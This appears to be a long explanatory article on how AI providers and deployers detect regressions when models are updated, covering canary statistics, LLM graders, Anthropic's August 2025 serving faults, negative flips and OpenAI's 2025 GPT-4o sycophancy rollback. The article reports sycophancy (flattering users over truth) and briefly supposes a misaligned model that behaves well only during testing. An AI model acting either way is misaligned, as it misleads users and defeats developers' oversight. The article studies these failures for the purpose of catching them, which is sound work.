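An assistant that gives a billion responses a day can collect 43,500 from a 1% canary in about six minutes. A company with 20,000 responses a day and a 5% canary needs 43 days. Comparing the canary with all the remaining traffic, instead of a control of the same size, nearly halves the time, to more than three weeks. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a new prompt to 5–10% of traffic and watching it for 24–48 hours. At 20,000 responses a day, that yields at most 4,000 canary responses, enough to detect a rise from 1.0% to about 1.7% against a control of equal size. A small company that follows this advice can catch a badly broken prompt but will usually miss one that is only slightly worse.

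### When another model does the grading

These figures assume that every response is correctly classified as good or failed. Error codes identify crashes, but teams usually have a second language model grade responses for problems such as wrong medical answers or subtle bugs in programs, since people cannot read 87,000 responses for every release.

Suppose the automatic grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. Out of 1,000 responses from the old version, 10 are failures and the grader flags 8 of them. It also flags about 50 of the 990 good answers. Roughly six flags in seven are therefore false, and the real failures make up a small part of the signal. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relation, which for these numbers is:

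measured failure rate = 0.80 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.75 × p

The old version then measures 5.75% and the new one 5.90%. The difference has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.15 points, while the false flags have made the background much noisier. Lehr's rule now gives:

n ≈ 16 × 0.05825 × 0.94175 / 0.0015² ≈ 390,000 responses per group

The table applies the same two calculations to other differences.

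| True failure rate, old and new | Responses per group, perfect grading | Responses per group, this grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 20% | 36 | 78 |
| 1.0% and 2.0% | 2,400 | 16,400 |
| 1.0% and 1.2% | 43,500 | 390,000 |
| 1.0% and 1.1% | 166,000 | 1,550,000 |

The first row is the broken price service, and it explains why canaries work so well for that sort of fault.

If the grader's error rates are known, subtracting 0.05 from the measured rate and dividing the result by 0.75 recovers the true rate, a correction that medical statisticians have used since the 1970s. This removes the bias in the estimate, but the comparison still needs 390,000 responses because the correction doesn't remove the noise from the false flags. Estimating the grader's error rates also requires answers that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues asked whether those labels might be better used to grade the model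 directly. On human preference votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models, direct human grading was more precise than any of the seven automatic graders they examined, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even a small grader was more precise than direct human grading.

In a canary comparison, most of the grader's bias cancels if it makes the same mistakes on both versions. But a new model often writes differently, with longer answers or another tone, which may change the grader's error rate. If the grader wrongly flags 5% of good answers from the old version and 5.15% from the new one, the increase looks just like the real regression in the example. A decrease of the same size would hide such a regression. Collecting more responses does not help, because the error is systematic. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge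 Estimation* (2026) warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest leftover bias can make the worse one appear better, and recommends measuring the grader's accuracy on each model separately.

### What a canary without failures rules out

A team may see no cases of a rare, serious failure during the canary even if its true rate is above zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the highest rate compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is 3/n.

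The rule comes from finding the failure rate p that gives a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n independent tries. When p is small, the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

A model that produces 50,000 canary responses without a failure can therefore still have a failure rate as high as 3/50,000, or 6 in 100,000. At a billion responses a day, that would be 60,000 failures a day. If the grader misses a fifth of failures, the upper limit rises to 7.5 in 100,000, and someone must still review the 2,500 or so good responses that the grader flags by mistake. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes three million responses without a failure.

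The same reasoning applies to small experiments on random output. In the study of medical device documents, each prompt was run only five times a day. According to the paper, five identical answers rule out only a chance of change above 45% per run.

The canary comparison assumes that failures occur at random. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might behave well throughout the canary.

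### Responses from the same user

Lehr's rule also assumes that responses are independent, but responses from the same user are not. A programmer who works in a rare language asks about it all day, and if the model handles that language badly, most of the failures in the group may come from that one person. Responses within a conversation are even more closely related, because the model reads its own earlier answers, and a mistake in the second can cause errors in the tenth.

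Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per user and ρ measures how alike one user's responses are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 20 responses per user and a ρ of 0.05, the required sample grows from 43,500 responses to about 85,000. With 200 responses per user, which a coding tool can easily reach in a few days, the original 43,500 would come from only 218 people, and the required sample grows to about 476,000.

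Teams can handle this by assigning each user to one version and treating each user's failure rate as one data point. This also keeps each conversation on a single version. However, the team then needs many users, and more traffic from the same people helps very little.

### Anthropic's three faults in August 2025

In early August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. It found three separate faults in the systems that serve the models. Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

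| Fault | Began | Models affected | How Anthropic ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Repaired the routing from September 4; the repair reached Google's cloud by September 16 and Amazon's by September 18 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, Sonnet 4 until September 2 | Rolled back on September 2 |
| Compiler bug | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12; also for Sonnet 4, as a precaution |

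The routing error sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version of Sonnet 4 with a much larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how traffic was distributed among servers misrouted many more requests, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The share never rose above 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

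About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. At a rate of 0.8% per request, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of hitting the fault at least once. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to have the next one go there too. Some people therefore had repeated problems while others noticed none, and their reports online conflicted.

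The corrupted output came from a faulty setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. A change meant to speed up the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the text. An English question could get an answer with a Thai greeting in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. According to the notice that Willison reproduced in August, Opus 4.1 was degraded for 56.5 hours, until the early morning of August 28, and Anthropic had rolled back a new version of its serving software for that model. The dates match this fault, which affected Sonnet 4 for another five days.

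The compiler bug dated back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers discovered that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The model computed its probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) converted some operations to 32 bits to run faster. When the 16-bit and 32-bit results differed on which token was most probable, the software could drop that token.

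In late August 2025 the engineers rewrote the code that picks tokens. They believed this had fixed the underlying problem, so they removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a worse fault. The software used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the fault appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic has since moved to the exact method and does some more of the arithmetic in 32 bits, which is slightly less efficient.

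*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, shows that the extent of the faults was still uncertain in September. On September 9 the log listed two faults as resolved. Three days later Anthropic added that the second had also affected Opus 3, which it rolled back that day.

Anthropic's engineers normally run benchmarks and safety tests, try the new version by hand, and deploy it to small canary groups before a wider release. The company does not say how large those groups were or which of the three changes went through them, but it gives several reasons why its checks missed the faults. Its evaluations did not capture the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a stray character breaks a program, for example, the model may repair it after receiving the error message, so a benchmark records a success even though the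 user had a worse session. The evaluations were also noisy, and Anthropic admits relying on them too heavily. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on August 29, nobody connected them with that day's routine traffic change.

An average can hide a fault like the first one. If misrouted requests failed 11% of the time and normal ones 1% (these rates are invented, since Anthropic published none), misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall failure rate from 1.00% to 1.08%. Detecting that increase would take about 257,000 responses per group. If the engineers had compared the two kinds of server directly, they would have needed only about 90 responses from each.

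A small canary might also have missed the compiler bug. The bug depended on batch size, which depends on traffic, so lightly loaded canary servers might never have formed the batches that triggered it.

### What larger canaries and better evaluations buy

It is partly true that Anthropic's canaries were too small and its tests too weak. Anthropic has promised better tests, but larger canaries and better tests have different limits.

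A larger canary lets a team detect smaller differences, but doubling the number of responses shrinks the smallest detectable difference by only about 30%. Exposing more users does little harm when the regression is small, since 43,500 responses at a 1.2% failure rate contain only 87 more failures than they would at 1.0%. Most of the expense is grading, because the comparison with the imperfect grader needs 780,000 graded responses, each requiring another model call. A severe fault would do real damage in a canary of that size, so teams still need the tiny first stage. A company with little traffic cannot run a canary that large.

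Teams with more data are also tempted to check more metrics. A team that tests a dozen independent metrics at 5% significance has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm for a good release. Testing at 1% lowers this to 11%, but Lehr's table then replaces the 16 in his rule with 23.5, which raises the 43,500 responses to about 64,000. Checking the results every hour and stopping at the first alarm raises the false alarm rate again. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes methods for continuous checking that let the team choose an acceptable false alarm rate and aim to keep the delay before a real alarm short. A longer canary also leaves more time for the incoming data to shift, which changes the conditions of the comparison. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) observes that the canary method has had little formal study for models whose incoming data keep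 shifting.

Better evaluations can catch faults that a live canary would miss, because the testers choose the prompts and can repeat them. The broader set of tests that Anthropic ran in April 2026 found the 3% drop caused by the length limit in Claude Code's system prompt. Such tests need many runs too. Detecting a drop of 3 percentage points from a 70% success rate takes about 3,800 attempts per version by Lehr's rule. With an 89-task benchmark like Terminal-Bench 2.1, that means up to 43 runs of every task, and some of those tasks take an agent a long time. The tests also cover only what the testers thought to include.

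*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends shadow traffic as a stage between offline tests and the canary. The provider copies live requests to the new version, records its answers and shows users only the old version's. The sample can grow without exposing anybody to the new version, and both versions answer the same prompts, which removes one source of noise. However, the provider pays for every copied answer and never learns how a user would have reacted to it. An agent's work is also hard to copy, because two versions cannot both send the same email or edit the same file.

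Changes that should not affect the output at all, including all three of the August 2025 changes, can be tested much more cheaply than by grading answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the probabilities of the most likely candidates. The test repeats this several times, averages the probabilities and compares them with earlier averages. On five small open models, it could detect changes as small as one step of further training. Running it every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods. The researchers also monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found dozens of points at which the model had probably changed.

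Outsiders can use this check only where the provider reveals the probabilities, as 23% of the services reachable through the marketplace OpenRouter did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for similarly cheap tests that a customer without any special access could run. The provider can always see the probabilities, so it could run the check on every type of server after every change to the serving code. The check might still have missed the compiler bug, which appeared only at particular batch sizes, and a one-letter prompt would not have shown that long conversations were going to the wrong servers. It also cannot judge a new set of weights, whose probabilities are supposed to change, so the team still has to count failures for those.

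## Updates that are better on average and worse for some uses

Counting failures shows whether a new version fails more often than the old one, but not whether the two fail on the same requests. Suppose a shop uses a language model for ten jobs and tries a new version on each.

| Job | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a product description | right | right |
| Add up an invoice | wrong | right |
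| Return an order as JSON, with no other text | right | wrong |
| Summarise a complaint | right | right |
| Write a database query | wrong | right |
| Sort emails by department | right | right |
| Find the delivery date in a letter | right | right |
| Explain the refund rules | wrong | right |
| Reply in at most 160 characters | right | wrong |
| Work out the import duty | wrong | wrong |

An update can raise a model's accuracy from 60% to 70% and still break two jobs that used to work. For example, a shop's order software may need the model's output in JSON, a strict text format that other programs read. If the new version puts a friendly sentence before the JSON, the software rejects every order from the day of the update, and better results on invoices do not make up for that.

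A regression is something that worked in the old version and works worse in the new one. It can be a matter of degree, such as JSON output that was valid 99% of the time and is now valid 95% of the time. A negative flip is a single input that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version loses:

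negative flip rate = (old right and new wrong) / (old right)

For the shop this is 2/6, or 33%. Accuracy doesn't show this because it reflects only the net change, three repairs minus two breakages. An update that repaired one job and broke none would show the same ten-point gain.

Real updates, like the shop's, can be better on average and worse for some uses. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive versions of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma, four model families with downloadable weights. On 3,000 hard multiple-choice questions, Qwen2 got 999 right and its successor, Qwen2.5, got 1,245 right. Qwen2.5 gained 520 questions that Qwen2 had missed, but it missed 274 that Qwen2 had answered correctly.

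The study covers five updates, each within one model family, and six benchmarks. Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations, and all 30 contained negative flips. The negative flip rate ranged from 2.6%, for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 on school maths, to 55.2%, for a Mistral update that raised accuracy on competition-style maths by 1.8 points.

Some of these flips are probably noise, because Sheng and Lu took one answer per version, and rounding can turn a right answer into a wrong one even at temperature 0. On the hardest multiple-choice set, the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model that guesses gets some questions right by luck, and its successor gets many of those wrong by guessing differently. The flip rates of 29–47% on that set are therefore weak evidence of lost ability. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and large commercial models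 may flip less often.

### How often the outcome changes

A team can measure change between versions without deciding which answers are right. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a drift statistic for this:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from normal traffic and g is what the system does with it, such as answering, declining, passing it to a person or authorising an action. D is the probability that the two versions do different things with the same request. A team estimates D on a regression set, a fixed collection of requests that it reruns on every version. If 40 of 1,000 requests have a different outcome, the estimate is 4%, and somebody can read those 40.

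The statistic has limits, two of which Abbas and colleagues point out. A change may be an improvement, so a high D is only a reason to investigate. If the shop scored its ten jobs as right or wrong, five would have changed, and D would be 50% for an update that raised accuracy. D also misses changes in content. If an assistant used to quote a 30-day return period and now quotes 14 days, it has answered both times, so D stays at zero.

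Some of the disagreement between an old and a new version can come from random output. If a system passes a request to a person in 10% of runs, two runs of the same version will differ on that request 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. A team therefore first needs to measure how often two runs of the old version differ, and count only disagreement above that rate as drift.

D also gives every change the same weight, although some failures do far more damage than others. Abbas and colleagues multiply the probability of each kind of failure by the damage it does and add up the results. Suppose an update cuts small mistakes, which cost $0.10 each, from 4% of requests to 2%, but raises wrongly paid refunds, which cost $200 each, from 1 in 10,000 requests to 3 in 10,000. The overall failure rate halves, while the expected damage per request rises from 2.4 cents to 6.2 cents. For harms that nobody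 can sensibly price, such as a severe clinical error, they would set a maximum probability that an update may not exceed, whatever it improves elsewhere, and apply it separately to each group of people affected. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, and someone still has to judge what the limits and prices should be.

### Can anything predict which answers will break?

If a cheap signal marked the requests that an update was about to spoil, a provider could treat those requests differently. Sheng and Lu tested seven kinds of signal. Some come from a single model:

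- Confidence is the probability that the model gives to its chosen option. For longer text it is the average log-probability of the tokens.
- The logit margin is the gap between the scores of the two leading options.
- Attention entropy measures how widely the model's attention is spread over the prompt.

The other measures compare the old model with the new one. On multiple-choice questions, output divergence measures how much the probabilities of the answer options have changed. For longer answers, both models score the same existing text token by token. Likelihood drift is the difference between the probabilities they assign to that text. Token divergence compares their probabilities for the 50 most likely tokens at each step. Representation drift measures how much the model's internal state has changed.

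A signal is useful only if it improves on predictions made from the new model's confidence alone. The researchers therefore fitted a simple statistical model to confidence alone, added one signal at a time, and tested the predictions on held-out data. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flip gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen answer that survived the update. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

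On the 3,000 multiple-choice questions, confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85, and the other single-model signals rarely improved on it. Output divergence scored close to 1, but for the trivial reason that any change from a correct answer is wrong, so it mostly detects flips that have already happened. Confidence was usually enough for school maths too. On harder maths, likelihood drift and token divergence helped for three of the five updates, and on programming tasks they helped more often than any other signal.

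The same signal could help with one update and hurt with another. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, token divergence raised the score by 0.34 for the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 but lowered it by 0.14 for the Mistral update. Combining several signals rarely beat using the best single one.

The old model's low confidence in an answer predicted flips fairly well on multiple choice but barely better than chance on HumanEval, so the flips are not simply the hardest questions. On the large jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3, which the study treats separately, the multiple-choice answers that flipped tended instead to be ones the old model had been confident about.

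Sheng and Lu suggest that the form of the answer explains much of this. A multiple-choice answer depends on one decision, so the model's certainty about that decision captures most of the risk. A program can be fluent throughout and still fail a test because of one line. They call this a hypothesis, and it does not explain why two updates differ on the same task. The small number of flips may explain part of that difference, since each update produced only 10 to 17 on HumanEval.

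These scores also depend on knowing which old answers were right. Without that knowledge, the score for confidence fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63 on the multiple-choice questions, because a low-confidence answer could just as easily belong to a question that both versions get wrong. The scores for some measures that compare the two versions fell less. For the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 on HumanEval, the score for likelihood drift fell only from 0.80 to 0.76.

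### Sending the riskiest requests to the old model

Selective fallback means serving the new model by default and sending the requests the update is most likely to have broken to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried it with fallback limited to 10% of requests. The table shows the results when they chose the 10% by comparing versions. The number of good answers lost is derived from their other figures.

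| Update and task | Negative flips | Flips repaired | Correct new answers lost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, school maths | 45 | 12 | 16 | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, short programs | 26 | 8 | 8 | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 17 | 5 | 2 | +1.8 points |

Random selection would have repaired about a tenth of the flips, so the signals did better than chance at finding them. But the old model also fails at things the new one has learned to do. Qwen2.5 got 45 school maths answers wrong that the old model had got right, but corrected 166 others, so a signal had to select newly wrong answers at almost four times the rate of newly right ones to break even. On those questions, the new model's confidence repaired 18 flips, more than token divergence did, but it repaired none on HumanEval.

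Selective fallback raises accuracy only when the flips it repairs outnumber the good answers it discards. This is easiest when the new version is barely better than the old one, and hardest after a large improvement, when a provider has the least reason to use the old version. Sheng and Lu's one clear gain was three more correct answers out of 164, and they chose the signal for each case after seeing the results. A real service must choose in advance, so it should expect a smaller gain.

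It also takes more computation than you might expect from the 10% figure. The old model has to process every request so that the two versions can be compared. The signal used for the Gemma result also requires the old model's own complete answer, so the service has to generate both answers every time.

Most customers cannot try this anyway, because providers of closed models do not share the internal numbers that the comparisons use. A cruder and probably more reliable method is to sort requests by type of job. If the shop's tests show that the new version breaks JSON, the shop can send all its JSON jobs to the old version and everything else to the new one. This requires only an ordinary feature flag and a provider that still offers the old version.

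### What a deployer can check

The provider runs the model, and the deployer builds a product on it. The shop is a deployer, and it may learn of an update only when orders stop arriving. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. A product that ran those programs without anyone checking them would have broken, whatever caused the drop.

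*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that deployers treat a model as software engineers treat any outside component, and adopt a new version only after testing it. The deployer sets measurable requirements for the model in a production contract. A test suite groups prompts by the kind of damage a failure would do, and the deployer scores each group separately. A compatibility gate compares each score with the contract and holds back the update if any group falls short.

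One example is an assistant that writes server code. At least 95% of its database code must pass the unit tests, all of its JSON must be valid, and none of its code may violate the security rules. When a group of tests fails, the deployer can adapt the prompt, change the workflow or switch to a fallback, then rerun the tests. The test suite also records the model's name and the time of each run, so someone can later see what changed and when.

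The team tested the idea on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, using 25 prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output. They ran each prompt three to five times by hand. Authentication and database code remained stable, but the results of JSON tasks varied a good deal. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of the requested Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and some models added explanations to answers that should have contained only code. These faults would cause problems for a program reading the output, even though a benchmark of programming skill would not penalize them.

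The trial shows that the procedure is workable, but it is much weaker evidence of how often updates break things. Chishti and colleagues describe individual failures without giving pass rates that would show how an overall score hid them. Some of their comparisons are between models of different size and price, which a deployer would expect to differ. They used the models through Anthropic's chat website, where the company can change the system prompt at any time.

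They also report that Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and one that failed a check for safe encoding the next, and they suggest that an unannounced change to Anthropic's systems was the cause. Chance could explain the difference just as well. If the model made that mistake in one run out of five, a tester who ran the prompt five times would see no failure about a third of the time.

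Strict contracts are affected by the same randomness. A model that produces valid JSON 99% of the time has only a 28% chance of completing 25 prompts, run five times each, without an error. A gate that allows no errors would usually reject this model, and one that allows a few would sometimes accept a model that had become worse. The researchers set their thresholds by intuition and list this as an open problem. For JSON, the shop could also avoid the problem by checking each answer in software and asking again when the format is wrong, so that a format error causes a short delay instead of a broken order.

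Writing tests also takes work, and part of it can be automated. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a tool that makes small changes to an input, such as adding an extra space or a typing error, and checks that the model's answer stays the same. The tool uses only examples that both versions classify correctly in their original form, and a serious drop in the pass rate blocks the release. In one case, retraining raised a model's accuracy from 46% to 73% while its pass rate for extra spaces fell from 69% to 45%.

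Hossain and colleagues tested BERT-type classifiers, which sort text into categories and are much simpler than chat models. Their tool flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons and classified 11 as serious enough to block a release. The pass rate is informative only alongside accuracy, because a classifier that gave every input the same label would pass all the tests that add extra spaces to the input.

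A compatibility gate can block an update only if the deployer decides whether to adopt it. If the provider replaces the model served under an existing name, the same tests can only detect problems after the change.

### What pinning a snapshot freezes

Deployers get that choice by pinning, which means requesting a dated snapshot by name instead of whatever version is newest. Pinning keeps the weights the same, so the shop can test a new version for as long as it needs while customers stay on the old one, then switch when the tests pass.

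Pinning a model version fixes its weights, but the other layers can still change. Anthropic's serving faults of August 2025 reached customers under unchanged model names, and a provider can also adjust its safety filters. A deployer who has pinned a version should therefore keep running the tests on it, since a sudden drop in the results then points to something other than the weights. Users of a finished product such as a chat app usually can't request a snapshot.

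The same product name can refer to different versions of a model. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT but kept the earlier ones, under the same names, in ChatGPT Work and its coding tool Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) calls them the July and August versions.

A deployer who pins a model snapshot also misses the fixes in newer versions. When the provider retires the snapshot, the changes from several updates arrive together, which makes it harder to tell which one broke a job. Testing each new version as it appears, even without adopting it, spreads out the work.

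### Which version was the last good one?

Release engineers roll back to the last known good version, the most recent one that worked. The choice is obvious for the broken price service, but it can be much less clear for a model, as OpenAI's update of GPT-6 Luna on October 29, 2026 shows.

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Luna to ChatGPT's free and Go plans on October 7 and updated it three weeks later to give shorter, less flattering answers. According to Infobae (2026), OpenAI published an addendum to the model's system card on the day of the update, showing that the new version makes more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of the company's measures. It still makes fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. OpenAI shows the error rates only in a chart.

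| Measure | October 7 version | October 29 version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average answer length, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

HealthBench is OpenAI's set of health questions, scored out of 100. The largest drop is on its harder questions. The main score is adjusted for answer length, so the new version's shorter answers should not account for all of its drop. The new version's mental health score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old version's is similar, the three-point drop is a little over two standard errors of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. All five scores fell.

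OpenAI released the update together with evidence of its drawbacks, so they were a known tradeoff, not a fault the tests had missed. Outsiders can quantify the decline in health advice but not the gain in candour. Infobae cites the AI news site Mixed, which noted that OpenAI's announcement contains no sample conversations or comparative results for the reduction in flattery.

The last good version of Luna therefore depends on the complaint. If an answer contains a wrong dose, the last good version is October 7's, but going back to it would make ChatGPT praise every bad idea again. Users of the free plan cannot choose the version because OpenAI sets one default for all of them.

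The choice of baseline matters as much. The October 29 version is more factually accurate than the August version but less accurate than the October 7 version. A gate that compares each version only with its predecessor can also let quality decline gradually. In Hossain and colleagues' tool, each accepted version becomes the baseline for the next. If the gate allows a loss of up to five points, five updates that each lose four points will all pass, and the model will end up 20 points worse.

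Choosing the version that wins on most measures does not settle the matter either. Suppose version A scores 3, 2 and 1 on accuracy, brevity and candour, version B scores 1, 3 and 2, and version C scores 2, 1 and 3. B beats A on two of the three measures, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two. A company following this rule could replace A with B, B with C, and C with A, and count each change as an improvement.

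Unlike a comparison of versions, a production contract sets fixed thresholds, which avoid both problems. A deployer's last known good version is the latest one that met every condition of the deployer's own contract. A health information service would probably have stayed with the October 7 model if it could, and a service that helps people write might have switched at once. When no version meets every condition, the deployer has to decide which condition to relax or divide the work between two versions.

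## When the live metric approves a worse model

Unlike deployers that run their own tests, ChatGPT's users cannot refuse an update, so they depend on the checks OpenAI makes before it changes the default model. One of those checks is a live test of how users respond. In April 2025, that test favoured an update to GPT-4o, then the default model. The updated model flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, meaning that a model pleases people at the expense of the truth.

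### Failure and approval

An error code from the price service means a shopper asked for a price and didn't get one, whatever the shopper thinks of the shop. A thumbs-up means only that a user liked an answer when they read it. If users like some answers that don't help them, a model can get more thumbs-ups while serving them worse.

Suppose a man asks an assistant whether to put his savings into a restaurant on a street with no foot traffic. The old version points out the problem, and he closes the app, annoyed. The new version calls the plan brilliant, so he gives it a thumbs-up and comes back the next day. The new version scores better on ratings and daily use, and he would probably also prefer its answer if he saw both side by side. If the restaurant fails a year later, nothing in the test data will connect the loss to the answer.

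A thumbs-down is closer to an error code, because it usually means something went wrong. But contented users don't press it, so thumbs-downs can fall because the model makes fewer mistakes or because it flatters users more.

More data does not help when a live metric favors a worse model. If users prefer the more flattering version in 55% of side-by-side comparisons, 1,000 comparisons are enough to detect that preference. A million would measure it more precisely, but it would still be poor evidence that the answers are better.

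OpenAI had relied on user preference before. In its *Model Release Notes*, it justified an August 2024 update to GPT-4o by saying that ChatGPT users "tend to prefer" it. The company added that it would have liked to tell people exactly how the responses differed, but was still researching how to measure this.

### How OpenAI built the April update

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch. By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, all focused on personality and helpfulness. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data.

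To make better use of feedback, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each reward signal has a weight in training, so a new one reduces the influence of the others. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. Suppose that, under the old training recipe, an honest answer scores 5 points more than a flattering one, and that each of three changes cuts this lead by 2 points. Engineers who test each change separately see a 3-point lead, and the model stays honest. With all three changes, the honest answer trails by 1 point, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. Because training repeats this push over many steps, a small shift in the scores can produce a large shift in how the model answers.

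OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment. It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In an earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither post describes a version trained without the new reward signal, which would have shown how much the ratings contributed.

### Four reviews and a decision

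OpenAI put each candidate model through four kinds of review.

| Review | What it covered | What it found in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good results |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced model designers spend a long time talking to the model | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
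| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | No test for sycophancy |
| Small A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked the new version |

An A/B test gives two groups of users different versions at the same time and compares the results. It works much like a canary, but its main purpose is to learn which version users respond to better.

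The offline evaluations looked good because none of them tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process. The lack of a sycophancy evaluation is odd because the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages the behavior. Its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

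According to the same investigation, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the responses of one of these versions, later known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

User ratings therefore helped train the model to write answers that people like, and then helped decide, in the A/B test, whether the result was good enough to launch. A test that uses the same signal as the training cannot reveal that the signal was a poor guide, even if it confirms that the training worked.

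A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that HH felt off, too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some testers worried more about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal review, but they give different impressions of how clear the warning was.

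OpenAI launched anyway because of the positive signals from users, and has since said this was the wrong decision. Willison (2025) considers it the biggest mistake of the affair. The decision was easier to defend beforehand, when the company had only a vague unease to weigh against favorable numbers. Such unease is weak evidence against an update if testers have often felt the same about updates that turned out well, and OpenAI doesn't say how often they had.

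### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, finished it on Friday, and spent the next two days watching early usage, user feedback and internal signals. Users complained immediately. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday, chief executive Sam Altman admitted on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic, as Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reports. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

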